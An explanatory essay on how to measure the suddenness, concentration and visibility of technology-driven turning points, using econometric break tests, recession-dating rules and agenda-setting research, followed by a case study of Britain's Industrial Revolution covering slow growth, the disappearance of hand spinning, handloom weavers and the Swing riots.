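# How to recognise a sudden and visible turning point caused by technology

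## What counts as a turning point, and how suddenness, concentration and visibility are measured

A technological turning point is a period, short enough to date, after which an economy or a way of life follows a clearly different path. Most people barely noticed some very large changes as they happened, while whole countries remember the dates of some far smaller events.

An essay from the R Street Institute, a US think tank, gives examples of turning points that people could live through without noticing. A German farmer born in 1500 could have spent his whole life in one village, working as his parents had, while the Reformation and the printing press remade Europe. An English labourer born in 1760 might have heard of steam engines and spinning frames before he died in 1820, and still have spent his life digging ditches. By contrast, the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill off Alaska drew attention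 but did not change the course of any economy. *During Disaster* (2021), by DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, describes how the spill broke a long legislative deadlock and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

Three properties explain much of the difference. Suddenness is how fast a change happens, compared with the earlier trend and with the time people need to adjust. Concentration is how unevenly the change falls across places, occupations, age groups or firms. Visibility is how far the public, officials and markets notice the change while it is happening and agree on its cause. No field has an agreed checklist covering all three. The measures of suddenness come from econometrics and research on technological progress, those of concentration from the study of local labour markets, and those of visibility from political science. Economists who date recessions use rules that combine several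 criteria but, unlike the other approaches, count concentration against a turning point.

### Suddenness

Econometricians have the most exact tool here, the structural break test. A structural break is a date at which the statistical behaviour of a data series changes, such as its average or its growth rate. Gregory Chow published the classic version in 1960, for analysts who already have a date in mind. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, a set of lecture slides, gives the calculation, which for a simple trend line goes like this:

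1. Fit one line to the whole series. Square the gap between the line and each data point, and add up the squares. Call the total SSE.
2. Cut the series at the suspected date, fit a separate line to each part, and add up the squared gaps again. Call this total SSE(split). It cannot be larger than SSE, because two lines can always follow the data at least as closely as one.
3. Check whether the improvement is bigger than luck would produce, using the F statistic:

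F = [(SSE − SSE(split)) / k] ÷ [SSE(split) / (n − m)]

Here n is the number of observations, k is the number of coefficients that may change at the break, and m is the total number of coefficients in the split model. The numerator is the improvement in fit per extra coefficient, and the denominator is the remaining noise.

Suppose the series has 40 quarters. A line has two coefficients, its level and its slope, so k is 2 and m is 4. One line leaves squared errors totalling 100, and two lines leave 70. Then F is (30/2) ÷ (70/36), or about 7.7. In a series with no break and well-behaved errors, F would exceed roughly 3.3 by chance only one time in twenty, so the analyst would conclude that the trend changed.

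That threshold holds only if the analyst chose the date before looking at the data. In practice nobody knows the date, so the natural approach is to calculate F for every plausible quarter and keep the largest value. But the largest of 28 values will exceed the threshold far more often than a single value would, even when nothing has happened. In 1993 Donald Andrews worked out how large the maximum tends to get in a series without a break, and the resulting thresholds are much higher.

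*Nonstationarity II*, a chapter of an online econometrics textbook, has an example of how much higher the threshold is after a search. It uses data from 1962 to 2012 to test for a break in the relation between US GDP growth and the term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates. Three coefficients may change, and the candidate dates run from 1970 to 2005. The largest F is 6.65, at the fourth quarter of 1980. With a date fixed in advance, the 5% threshold would have been about 2.6. The 1980 break also exceeds the higher thresholds that apply after a search, which are 4.71 at the 5% level and 6.02 at the 1% level.

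Even the stricter thresholds can be too easy to pass when a series is short. Hansen ran a similar search on US GDP with seven coefficients and got a result just past the 1% threshold. But when Hansen simulated many series with no break in them, about one in ten produced a result at least as large, so the GDP result was no longer statistically significant.

Dating a break is a separate task from detecting one. The best estimate is the date that leaves the smallest squared errors, and the more sharply the errors dip around that date, the more an analyst can trust it. For GDP growth, Hansen found a shallow dip at the end of 1980, and one of the two standard methods gave a range of possible dates from 1981 to 2011. For the volatility of growth, the dip was sharp and fell in 1983, when the variance dropped from 14.8 to 4.9. The narrower of the two methods put that break, which economists later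 named the Great Moderation, within three quarters. Few households probably noticed that quarterly growth figures had become steadier, so a well-dated break can still have almost no visibility.

A series may also break more than once. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard methods for that case, including a fast way to search for several break dates together. A simpler approach is to find one break, split the series there, and test each piece again.

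*Nonstationarity II* warns that a search for a break at an unknown date also gives a positive result when a relationship drifts slowly. A high F statistic therefore shows that one set of coefficients describes the whole period badly, but not that the change happened within a single quarter.

The other limit is at the end of the series. With only a handful of observations after a supposed break, the second line can fit almost anything, so analysts usually exclude the first and last 15% of the data when they search for break dates. In a quarterly series of 107 observations, from the start of 2000 to the third quarter of 2026, the last date the search can consider falls in mid-2022, some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Andrews designed another test for recent breaks, which compares the latest stretch of data with every earlier stretch of the same length. This test helps, but it is still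 limited by having only a few years of data, and confirming a break in the economic statistics will require more.

Break tests also need long, regular data series, which seldom exist for technologies. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, describes a rougher measure that works on patchy records. It divides the size of a jump by the previous yearly gain, which gives the years of progress the jump represents at the earlier rate. It then subtracts the years that actually passed. If a technology had been gaining two units a year and then went from 600 units to 800 in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The group counts a jump of more than ten years as substantial and one of more than a hundred as large.

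The result depends heavily on the earlier rate of progress. If progress had been 20 units a year, the same rise to 800 would have been ten years of progress in five, and the resulting five-year jump would have been too small to report. A modest improvement in a nearly stagnant field can therefore produce an enormous figure.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) applied the measure to 38 trends. Twenty of them had at least one jump of ten years or more, but only ten events produced a jump of over a century that clearly departed from a well-established trend. The researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so these counts are closer to an upper bound than to a typical rate.

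Whether a technology appears to cause a sudden jump depends partly on what is measured. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but brought no clear gain in energy per dollar. Penicillin caused no ten-year jump in US deaths from syphilis. AlexNet, a neural network whose 2012 contest win many researchers remember as the start of the current AI boom, caused no such jump in image-recognition errors, though the comparison is weak because the earlier trend was only two years long. This collection suggests that leaps are much easier to find in what machines can do than in how people live. Of the 88 substantial jumps, 73 were in features of products, such as the size of ships or the height of buildings. Eight trends, including society-wide outcomes such as syphilis deaths, fell outside the three most common categories. They had five jumps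 in total, all in one trend.

Suddenness also depends on how long people need to adjust, which neither method measures. Measuring that requires knowing who bears the change and what would have happened to them without it.

### Concentration

Economists who study local labour markets compare how hard a shock hits different places. The simplest summary is the rate of job loss in the most affected places divided by the average rate. Suppose a country has 160 million workers, in 100 regions of 1.6 million each, and a new technology eliminates 2 million jobs. That total is the same in every cell of this table.

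| Where the losses fall | Over ten years | In one year |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly across all 100 regions | 0.125% of local jobs a year | 1.25% of local jobs |
| In five regions only | 2.5% of local jobs a year | 25% of local jobs |

In the mildest case, each region loses 2,000 jobs a year. In the harshest, each of five regions loses 400,000 jobs in one year, a quarter of the local total. The local rate of job loss is 200 times higher. Speed accounts for a factor of ten and concentration for a factor of twenty (25% divided by the national average of 1.25%).

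The ratio depends on where the statistician draws the boundaries. Suppose the same country publishes figures for only 20 large regions, and each of the five affected areas lies in a different one. Those five regions now each show a loss of 5%, and the ratio falls from 20 to 4, though the actual losses are the same. For this reason, boundaries that follow where people live and work are better than administrative ones. The same problem arises with occupations, where a loss that looks small among "office workers" may be a collapse among translators.

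Another useful comparison is with churn, the ordinary loss and creation of jobs each year as firms close, shrink, open and grow. If one job in ten disappears in a normal year, a round number used only for illustration, and employers create about as many, each region normally loses 160,000 jobs a year. The mildest case raises that to 162,000. Statisticians would struggle to detect the difference, and a worker who lost a job would find about the usual number of vacancies. The harshest case raises it to 560,000, and local employers would have to create jobs at three and a half times the normal pace just to keep employment level. The number of years of ordinary job creation that a loss would use up is the nearest thing to a measure of adjustment time.

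The comparison misses falls in employment that occur because employers stop creating jobs. Dismissals then look normal, and the people harmed are those who would otherwise have been hired.

### Visibility

Concentrated harm is easier to see, and political scientists include this concentration in their main concept for public attention, the focusing event. John Kingdon coined the term in a 1984 book on how issues reach the US government's agenda. He argued that statistics alone often fail to get officials' attention and that a problem needs a push, which could be a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a policymaker's own experience.

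Thomas Birkland found this too loose to test. His 1997 definition, which DeLeo and colleagues still describe as the gold standard in research on disaster policy, requires an event to be sudden and relatively rare. The event must also do harm or reveal the possibility of future harm, and the harm must be one that falls, or could fall, on a definable area or community of interest. Finally, policymakers and the public must learn of the event "virtually simultaneously". Because the definition includes suddenness and concentration, visibility is not fully independent of them in this literature.

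Birkland kept only one of Kingdon's three senses of a focusing event, the crisis or disaster. *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (Birkland 2019), a conference draft, proposes dropping the other two, symbols and personal experiences, for good because they have no definite time and place. This is sensible for the study of disasters, but it leaves out a fair description of how a technology becomes a public issue. Kingdon's own example of a symbol was the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising price of high-tech medicine. Birkland puts technological change in a different class, as something that may seem sudden but tends to build over time. Under the narrow definition, a technology would hardly ever be a focusing event, though an accident or a mass lay-off that people trace to it could be.

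Researchers measure attention by counting mentions. DeLeo and colleagues counted quarterly mentions of infectious diseases in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* from 1995 to 2020, and estimated how the counts changed with the number of cases. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998), an earlier study of natural disasters and industrial accidents, found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Interest groups then often tried to widen or contain the debate.

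Birkland has since qualified the theory. He speaks of "potential" focusing events, because nobody can tell how much attention an event will draw until afterwards; his own studies looked at the two years after an event. He has also given up the assumption that an event teaches people what the real problem is. In the 2019 account, a large event becomes a symbol, and each side gives it the meaning that suits its cause. School shootings in the United States repeatedly dominate the agenda, but new policy does not often follow. An event can therefore have everyone's attention but leave people as divided as before, in which case it is not visible in the full sense, which includes agreement about the cause.

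DeLeo and colleagues, including Birkland, later refined the idea to deal with slow crises. They concluded that COVID-19 did not meet the classic definition, since experts had expected a pandemic and the harm was not confined to one area. It still took over the agenda. They see no clear boundary between an event and a run of statistics. When bad numbers accumulate fast enough, as in the Ebola epidemic of 2014, officials react much as they would to a disaster. A technology that displaces workers seems more likely to gain public attention this way, since the displacement may never happen on a single day.

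### Two rules that combine criteria

Economists have faced a similar problem for about a century in deciding when a decline counts as a recession. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, makes that decision. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. A decline has to meet the criteria of depth, diffusion and duration to some degree, but an extreme result on one can make up for a weak result on another, which is how the two-month slump of 2020 qualified. The committee looks at six monthly series, including employment, real income and industrial production, and gives them no fixed weights.

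Diffusion is close to the opposite of concentration. In the example above, a catastrophe in five regions out of a hundred might fail the NBER's test because the other 95 were doing fine. A recession and a concentrated technological shock are different kinds of event, so the absence of one is poor evidence that the other didn't happen.

The committee is also deliberately slow, waiting for revised data until it has no doubt about the date. Since 1980 it has announced the start of recessions 4 to 12 months after the fact, and their ends 8 to 21 months after. That delay is reasonable for an accurate historical record, but it makes the announcements of little use to anyone who has to act.

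In 2019 Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, proposed a faster rule that needs only the unemployment rate. *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* dates the start of a recession to when the three-month average of the national rate is at least half a percentage point above its lowest three-month average in the previous twelve months. This single threshold covers both size and speed. If two million people lost their jobs in one year and all kept looking for work, US unemployment would rise by a little over one point, enough to trigger the rule. Spread over ten years, the same losses would add about an eighth of a point a year and never trigger it. Because the rule uses a national average, it gives the same reading whether job losses are concentrated in five regions or spread across a hundred.

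The rule had a good record until July 2024, when the indicator reached 0.53. Sahm said when the figures came out that a recession had not arrived, according to Marketplace's *How reliable is the Sahm Rule as a recession indicator* (2024). Days earlier, she had warned that immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic were inflating the signal, Fortune (2024) reported. The rule does not distinguish between unemployment that rises because employers cut jobs and unemployment that rises because more people start looking for work.

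No recession followed. Two years after the signal, well beyond the committee's usual delay, NBER's *Business Cycle Dating* still listed February 2020 as the latest peak. Sahm's *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* had fallen to zero by September 2026. The Federal Reserve's interest rate cuts may have helped. *Sneaking unemployment rate means the U.S. economy is inching closer* (Pringle, 2025) mentions them as one reason the economy held up.

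The 2024 signal did reflect a real change in the labour market, though not a recession. In *A Year With No Jobs—But No Recession*, an early 2026 post on her newsletter Stay-At-Home Macro, Sahm expected revised data to show that hiring had weakened from the summer of 2024. Unemployment had risen by nearly one percentage point over three years, a slow rise with no precedent in postwar business cycles, while layoffs stayed low and new graduates struggled to find work. She wrote that structural shifts are "hard to assess in the moment" because they can be so slow.

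### The case against a single date

A turning point may be better understood as a period than as a date. The economist Carlota Perez has argued since 2002 that each technological revolution spreads in two periods of about three decades. In the first, the installation period, financiers invest heavily in the new technology, build its infrastructure and usually inflate a bubble. In the second, the deployment period, the technology becomes normal practice across the economy. She calls the time between them the turning point, when a crash and social unrest push governments to rewrite the rules. This institutional upheaval can be long. The management magazine strategy+business gives her range as two years for the Victorian railway panic to 15 years for the passage from the 1929 crash to the end of the Second World War.

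Perez gives each revolution an exact starting date, such as the opening of Arkwright's cotton mill in 1771 or the announcement of Intel's microprocessor in 1971. But in a passage from her book quoted in the technology business newsletter Stratechery, she says the revolution at that stage is only "a small fact and a big promise". Most people don't feel its effects until decades later.

Perez also applies the scheme to AI. In an essay for Project Syndicate, she places AI within the computing revolution that began in the 1970s and compares it to plastics, which transformed many industries midway through the age of mass production without starting a new age. If she is right, there may be no break attributable to AI alone.

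Perez's turning points are hard to date even in hindsight. Her 2002 book treated the dotcom crash as the turning point of the computing revolution. By 2019 she had added the 2008 financial crisis and was comparing the present to the 1930s. In *A Conversation with Carlota Perez* (Lebdioui, 2025), the golden age that should follow was still only a possibility. That implies a turning point of some 25 years, much longer than any of her earlier cases, and Stratechery suggests that the golden age may already have come and gone. Her prediction is hard to test if the turning point can be extended until the golden age arrives.

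When an era has no clear boundary, historians look for a cluster of datable events in different areas of life. For the end of the Middle Ages in Europe, the usual candidates are the fall of Constantinople in 1453, the Gutenberg Bible of about 1455, Columbus's first voyage in 1492 and Luther's theses in 1517, which cover politics, technology, exploration and religion. These events span 64 years, and their average date, about 1480, doesn't match any of them.

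## The Industrial Revolution in Britain: slow growth, lost spinning work and riots

Britain's Industrial Revolution was the move from hand work to machines, factories and coal, and historians usually place it between about 1760 and 1840. It changed ordinary life as much as anything in economic history, but national output grew so slowly at first that economists still disagree about when growth began. Over the same decades, machines destroyed hand spinning, which was probably the largest source of work outside farming, and most economic histories left that out. In the second half of 1830, rioters attacked more than 500 threshing machines in the largest wave of unrest England has known.

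### National growth

Until the 1980s, the standard account included a sharp acceleration in growth. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole published a pioneering attempt to measure the whole British economy over this period. They found that after 1785 output per head began to rise at more than three times its average rate for the rest of the century. They acknowledged that their data were patchy, and they had to fill many gaps with assumptions. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and C. Knick Harley reworked the estimates in the early 1980s, and most of the acceleration disappeared.

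Much of the revision came from the weights given to different industries. Cotton and iron grew very fast, but an industry adds to national growth in proportion to its size. To illustrate with round numbers, cotton growing by 6% a year adds 0.6 percentage points to national growth if it makes up 10% of the economy, but less than 0.2 if it makes up 3%. Crafts and Harley gave the fast-growing industries smaller weights in the early decades, when most people still worked in farming, building and trades that had hardly changed.

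*The Quest for the Industrial Revolution* (Wrigley, 2003) compares two estimates of how much British output per head grew between 1760 and 1831. Deane and Cole's older figures show a rise of 87%, or about 0.9% a year, while Crafts's growth rates imply a rise of only 29%, or about 0.35% a year. Estimates for the middle of the nineteenth century barely changed, so slower growth means that Britain must have been richer at the start. With 1831 set at 100, output per head in 1760 was about 53 on Deane and Cole's estimates and 78 on Crafts's. Much of Britain's lead over its neighbours therefore opened up before the famous inventions.

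In a later paper, Crafts used new evidence that more people already worked in industry in the mid-eighteenth century than previously thought. This somewhat raised the estimated growth of output per industrial worker, but did not change the overall picture of slow growth. Crafts also found that steam power brought sizeable gains only after 1830. Kishtainy (2025) explains in *A New Industrial Revolution?* that the industries using steam before then were too small a part of the economy for the gains to be large.

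If growth did not begin with the factories, it must have begun earlier, and the evidence for earlier centuries is thinner. Wages are among the best-recorded series, but they depended on population as well as technology. The Black Death of 1348 killed so many people that the survivors had more land each and could earn more. Wages rose for a century, then fell as the population recovered. Using those wages to measure technology would wrongly suggest a technological boom in the fifteenth century and a slump in the sixteenth.

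Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, separate the two influences with a simple equation:

w = φ + a − αl

Here w is the logarithm of the real wage, l is the logarithm of the number of workers, a is the logarithm of productivity and φ is a constant. The coefficient α measures how far wages fall when more people work the same land. The calculation has three steps:

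1. Estimate α from a moment when population changed for reasons unrelated to the economy. The Black Death is the obvious choice. The economists compare the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a law of 1351 tried to hold wages down, and get an α of 0.70.
2. For each decade from 1250 onwards, work out the wage that population alone would predict. Whatever is left over is productivity.
3. Look for dates at which the growth of that remainder changed.

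By the paper's estimate, the Black Death reduced England's population by 32%. With an α of 0.70, a fall of that size raises wages by about 31% even if productivity doesn't change. The same reasoning explains why growth seems to have started so late. England's population and wages were almost exactly the same in 1630 as in 1300. If productivity had risen in between, the same number of people would have earned more.

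After that, population and wages start to rise together. The most likely date for the break is 1600, but the evidence is spread over several decades. In the simplest version of the model, there is a 59% chance that the break came before 1640 and a 73% chance that it came before 1680. The more elaborate versions favour 1600 more strongly.

For the second break, by contrast, the economists assumed the date, 1810, and estimated only the size. Their estimate depends heavily on how they treat land.

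| Version of the model | Productivity growth per decade before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | After 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
| Adds capital and a model of population | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| Also lets land become less important after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

England's population grew from 6 million in 1740 to almost 20 million in 1860. If land had still been the main constraint on production, this growth should have sharply lowered wages. Wages rose instead, which the first two versions can explain only with an enormous burst of productivity growth. But land rents rose only modestly, even though the labour and capital using the land grew very fast. Bouscasse and colleagues take this as a sign that land was becoming less of a constraint, as coal and steam replaced wood, horses and muscle. Once they allow for that, a much smaller rise in productivity is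 enough to explain the rise in wages.

The paper acknowledges that this depends partly on how the change is classified. The escape from dependence on land itself resulted from new technology, and one could reasonably count it as productivity. The preferred version shows a smaller break in 1810 because it counts part of the change on another line of the accounts. Anyone who quotes the 5% figure as proof that the Industrial Revolution was mild should also consider the other two rows.

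Different data also give different dates. *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth* (Crafts and Mills, 2017) uses annual estimates of GDP per person from 1270. Apart from a jump after the Black Death, it finds almost no growth before 1663, then growth of 0.84% a year until 1707, 0.27% until 1822 and 1.03% after that. Crafts and Mills picked these dates by eye, starting from historians' accounts, and then checked that nearby dates fitted no better. Choosing dates after looking at the data makes the breaks look firmer than they are, which is also why a break test needs a stricter threshold when the date is found by searching. Crafts and Mills also mention an earlier study that allowed two breaks in a series running to 2011 and put them in 1582 and 1853.

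So the start of modern growth could reasonably be dated to 1582, 1600 or 1663, and the industrial acceleration to 1810, 1822 or 1853. In all these studies, a first, slow increase came long before the factories, and a second came well after the first factories opened. Even the second would have been hard to notice from one year to the next. Over a working life of 40 years, growth of 0.27% a year adds up to about 11%. Growth of 1.03% a year adds up to about 51%, which is a large change for a family but a gradual one.

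### What the economists of the time noticed

Some of history's best economists were writing in Britain during the Industrial Revolution, and they did not think unlimited growth was beginning. Adam Smith, who published *The Wealth of Nations* in 1776, thought that Holland was richer than England and that England was following the same path, towards the point where a country has its "full complement of riches" and can grow no further. He reasonably took Holland's lower interest rates as a sign that the Dutch were running out of profitable investments.

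Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would always tend to outrun food. David Ricardo wrote in 1817 that wages and profits must both suffer in the end, because nature had "limited the productive powers of the land". John Stuart Mill still worried about the same limit in the mid-nineteenth century.

Wrigley argues that the classical economists understood the old economy well but did not see how Britain could escape its limits. Almost all energy in that economy came from plants, as food for people, fodder for animals or wood for fires. All the plants that could grow in Britain in a year would have captured at most as much energy as about 40 million tons of coal, and people could use only part of that. By the early nineteenth century, British miners were digging up more than 20 million tons of coal a year. The constraint Ricardo described was real, but coal was weakening it as he wrote.

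Smith in particular had little reason to see a break, since on Crafts's figures output per head grew by only 0.01% a year between 1760 and 1780. Most workers also had no rise in pay to suggest that a new age had begun. Bouscasse and colleagues find that real wages in England fell slightly between 1730 and 1800, although productivity was rising. Historians call this Engels' Pause, after Friedrich Engels, who blamed it on factory owners keeping the gains. Bouscasse and colleagues put more weight on population growth, which lowered wages as fast as productivity raised them.

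By 1851, when London held the Great Exhibition of industrial products, no well-informed person doubted that Britain had the most productive economy in the world. National growth had become visible, but only some decades after it began to accelerate, and people saw it as Britain's lead over other countries rather than as a change in a particular year.

### Hand spinning

One occupation can suffer a disaster even while the national average changes slowly. Before spinning machines, people made all the thread for cloth by twisting fibre by hand. The spinner was usually a woman working at a wheel in her own home. Merchants delivered the wool, cotton or flax, collected the yarn and paid by the amount spun. Women fitted the work around harvests and childcare, and did most of it in winter.

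In *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, the historian Benjamin Schneider estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, worked at spinning around 1770. Nearly all were women and children. Schneider calls the 8% figure the more cautious one, since earlier research by Craig Muldrew had suggested perhaps 10% for England. Schneider's earlier working paper, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), estimated that up to 20% of women and children spun. Many worked part-time, so there were fewer full-time jobs. In *Stranded spinsters* (2018), Humphries and Schneider divided the supply of fibre by the amount one person could spin, and concluded that Britain may have needed more than 500,000 full-time spinners by 1750.

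Machines raised output per spinner more than a hundredfold between 1760 and 1830. Demand for yarn would have had to grow as much to keep every spinner employed, but it grew far less. In the 1851 census, factory spinning employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Schneider calculates that about 7.5% of the population would have had to find other work.

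Factories paid more than hand spinning had, perhaps twice as much, but most of the people who had lost spinning work lived too far away to take the new jobs. Hand spinning had been done almost everywhere, from East Anglia to the remote uplands. The first mills were built beside fast rivers in the Peak District and south-west Lancashire, and later ones clustered in steam-powered towns. A farm labourer's wife in Suffolk could not take a mill job in Lancashire unless the whole family moved, and the mills had few jobs for her husband. Many early mill owners had trouble recruiting families and took orphans from the workhouses.

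Nobody kept unemployment statistics, so it is harder to establish how quickly the work disappeared. Schneider instead compares what observers wrote about women's work at three dates. Around 1770 the farming writer Arthur Young toured England and reported spinning in more than half the places he described. In 1797 Frederick Eden surveyed the condition of the poor and found only a handful of places where work for women was scarce or seasonal. In 1834 a government commission on poor relief sent questions to parishes. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work for women, 14% reported none and 19% reported only seasonal work. Some parishes are counted in both the 34% and the 19%.

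Schneider also matched places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. More than 40% of them had spinning around 1770, and only one was short of work for women. In 1834 none reported any spinning, and half had little or only irregular work.

This is good evidence that spinning work disappeared, but weaker evidence that spinning machines caused all the unemployment that followed. Humphries and Schneider point out that demand for labour on grain farms was falling in the same decades, and the commission was looking for the causes of poverty. But many parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked, which suggests that local people linked it to the unemployment.

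The evidence fits a loss spread over about two generations, beginning in cotton in the 1780s and reaching wool and flax later. If the 700,000 jobs had gone at an even rate over 60 years, the loss would have been under 12,000 a year, which is slow for a population of nearly nine million. The losses were also spread widely across the country, so the ratio of the worst-hit region to the average would not have been very high. They were concentrated among women and children, one in five of whom lost work, and this would have been obvious in a table of employment by sex, had anyone compiled one.

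Schneider gives several reasons why later historians overlooked the loss of spinning work. Records of women's work are poor, because women combined several kinds of work and seldom had a formal occupation. Some scholars also believed that women had left paid work by choice, to look after their homes. And economic historians who relied on statistics had none to use. Humphries and Schneider note in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* that most library searches for displaced textile workers turn up many references to handloom weavers and few to hand spinners.

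### Weavers and bootmakers

The handloom weavers are better known than the hand spinners, partly because they had enjoyed unusual prosperity before their fall. In the 1780s the spinning machines that ruined the spinners began to produce large amounts of cheap yarn, which created more work for weavers. *The hand-loom weaver and the power loom* (Allen, 2018) describes how hand weaving expanded and earnings rose, making the 1790s the trade's "golden age".

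Allen argues that those high earnings helped bring about the weavers' own replacement. A power loom is worth buying if it saves more in wages than it costs to build and run. In the golden age, wages were high enough that even a fairly poor loom was worth buying, whereas only a very good one was when wages were low. This made the first commercial looms easier to develop. Inventors then improved them, cloth became cheaper, and the old skills lost their value.

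Many weavers stayed in the trade as it declined, working longer hours for less per piece. Kishtainy describes weavers in mid-nineteenth-century Manchester surviving on collapsing wages and 18-hour days. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) estimate that several hundred thousand weavers were displaced within a few decades, and note that the power-loom workers who replaced them were fewer and worse paid. The number of weavers affected was comparable to the number of spinners, but the weavers' loss was easier to see because pay was falling in a recognised trade that had once had a golden age. Spinners with no fibre to spin earned nothing, and their lost earnings were hidden within the family's budget.

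The decline of bootmaking, which mechanised in the second half of the nineteenth century, was even less visible. A study summarised in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2026) used 170 million individual census records from 1851 to 1911 to follow the trade task by task. About 152,000 artisan jobs disappeared and about 144,000 new jobs appeared. The old trade shrank mainly because young men stopped entering it, and machines rarely pushed out men who were already making boots by hand. An occupation can nearly vanish this way without mass dismissals to provoke protest, and only a count of new entrants would show the decline early.

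### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Threshing means beating grain loose from its husks. In 1800, men on English farms did it by hand with a jointed wooden flail. It kept them in work after the harvest and provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. One landowner near Canterbury said the barns in his parish, which had no machines, would keep at least fifteen men threshing until May.

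Andrew Meikle invented a threshing machine in 1786. Early models were expensive and kept breaking down, so the machines spread slowly until about 1810 and faster after that. Horse-powered machines raised output per worker about fivefold, and water-powered ones about tenfold. The machines could finish in weeks what had kept labourers busy for months, according to a policy brief by the economists Bruno Caprettini and Hans-Joachim Voth, quoted by the economics blog Conversable Economist (2019). Women and boys often did the work that remained.

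The riots began in Kent in August 1830. They took their name from "Captain Swing", the invented leader whose signature appeared on threatening letters to farmers. By 1832 there had been more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, including arson, looting and attacks on officials as well as machine-breaking. The army restored order, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Historians had long listed threshing machines among the causes of the riots, along with a poor harvest, the loss of common land, an overstretched system of poor relief and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. To find out how much the machines mattered, Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, needed to know where they were, but no register existed. They searched 118,758 issues of 60 regional newspapers, published between 1800 and July 1830, for the words "threshing machine". They found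 549 advertisements from 466 parishes, either for farms that came with a machine or from manufacturers listing their customers. They added machines mentioned in a series of official farming surveys, and matched the combined records to an existing database of riots.

The chance of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with at least one recorded machine, compared with 13.6% in parishes with none. The machines also seem to have raised winter unemployment, as labourers claimed. In 1834 it was about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread, while summer unemployment was no different.

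A doubled riot rate does not prove that machines caused riots. Something else, such as large farms with many hired men, could have led to both the machines and the riots. Farmers who feared trouble may also have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect. The records also miss most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had ever appeared in an advertisement.

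Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil type as an instrumental variable, meaning something that affected where machines went but had no other obvious connection with riots. Wheat was the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, and British farmers preferred to grow it on light soils because heavy clay held water and was hard to work. If machines caused riots, places with heavy clay should have had fewer machines and fewer riots.

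Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many recorded machines as parishes with none, and under 0.2 riots per parish compared with over 0.4. Soil type had no clear relation to population density, the share of people in farming or spending on poor relief. It also had no relation to unrest before 1830. This last result matters most, because if wheat districts had simply been more rebellious, they should have had more unrest in earlier decades too.

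The size of the effect is less convincing than its direction. A plain comparison with controls gives about 0.4 extra riots for each recorded machine, while the soil method gives about 6.5, although the average parish had only 0.3 riots. Unrecorded machines probably explain much of the higher estimate. If newspapers reported only about one machine in nine everywhere, as they did in the parishes where rioters attacked threshers, then 6.5 riots per recorded machine comes to roughly 0.7 per real machine. The poor harvest of 1830 might also have hurt wheat districts in ways that had nothing to do with machines, and the check on earlier decades cannot rule out a cause that was new that year.

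The machines caused more unrest in some places than in others. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the nearer half, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong, presumably because men who lost their winter work could leave for the towns. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, so that labourers could no longer keep a cow or a few sheep to fall back on. Caprettini and Voth call both results suggestive, because they come from a plain comparison that doesn't use the soil method.

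Everyone noticed the riots, which began in the Kent village of Elham in August 1830, but the technological change that helped to cause them had no single date or place. Threshing machines had been spreading for twenty years, and nothing about the technology changed that month. The loss of work built up gradually, and a bad harvest and news from abroad seem to have turned it into a crisis. Once the riots began, they spread from place to place, and parishes closer to Elham had more of them.

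### Why some losses led to riots

Hand spinning had provided far more work than threshing machines can have destroyed by 1830, yet its end is less famous than the Swing riots. One explanation is that spinners were women working alone at home, scattered across the country, while farm labourers were men who lost their wages in the same season and could gather in a crowd. Humphries and Schneider partly support this. They describe low-earning part-time workers as less visible, and say that families can absorb them in a way that hides their unemployment. Caprettini and Voth's finding that more densely populated parishes had more riots also fits this explanation.

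But in 1779 crowds in Lancashire did destroy spinning machinery at several sites, including Richard Arkwright's mill at Birkacre. In 1780 Parliament held an inquiry into the distress the machines were causing, and a booklet proposed taxing the machines because they replaced workers. Schneider thinks this may be the first proposal of its kind. An older history, *The Industrial Revolution*, links the disturbances of the time to an Act of 1782 against people who destroyed textiles and the tools for making them. It also mentions riots by spinners as early as 1753.

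Contemporaries were still noticing the loss of spinning work in 1794. A writer that year, in an extract reproduced by Fordham University, described travelling through counties where spinning machines had arrived and there was no hand work. A wife and four children had once added six or seven shillings a week to the family's income, but now the family depended entirely on the father's pay. The writer clearly observed technological unemployment, identifying the people affected, how much income they had lost and the cause.

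The Luddites are harder to reconcile with the idea that scattered home workers stay quiet. From 1811 stocking knitters in the Midlands, cloth finishers in Yorkshire and weavers in Lancashire broke machines at night and sent letters in the name of an imaginary leader, Ned Ludd. Many of the knitters and weavers worked at home or in small workshops, just as spinners did. Snow (2026), in *We Can Do Better than Luddism*, lists their methods, including songs as well as threats, and adds that they lost. The government sent troops and in 1812 made frame-breaking punishable by death. Working at home did not prevent these men from organising, but they lived close together in districts where one trade dominated, and they had skills and a shared trade identity to defend.

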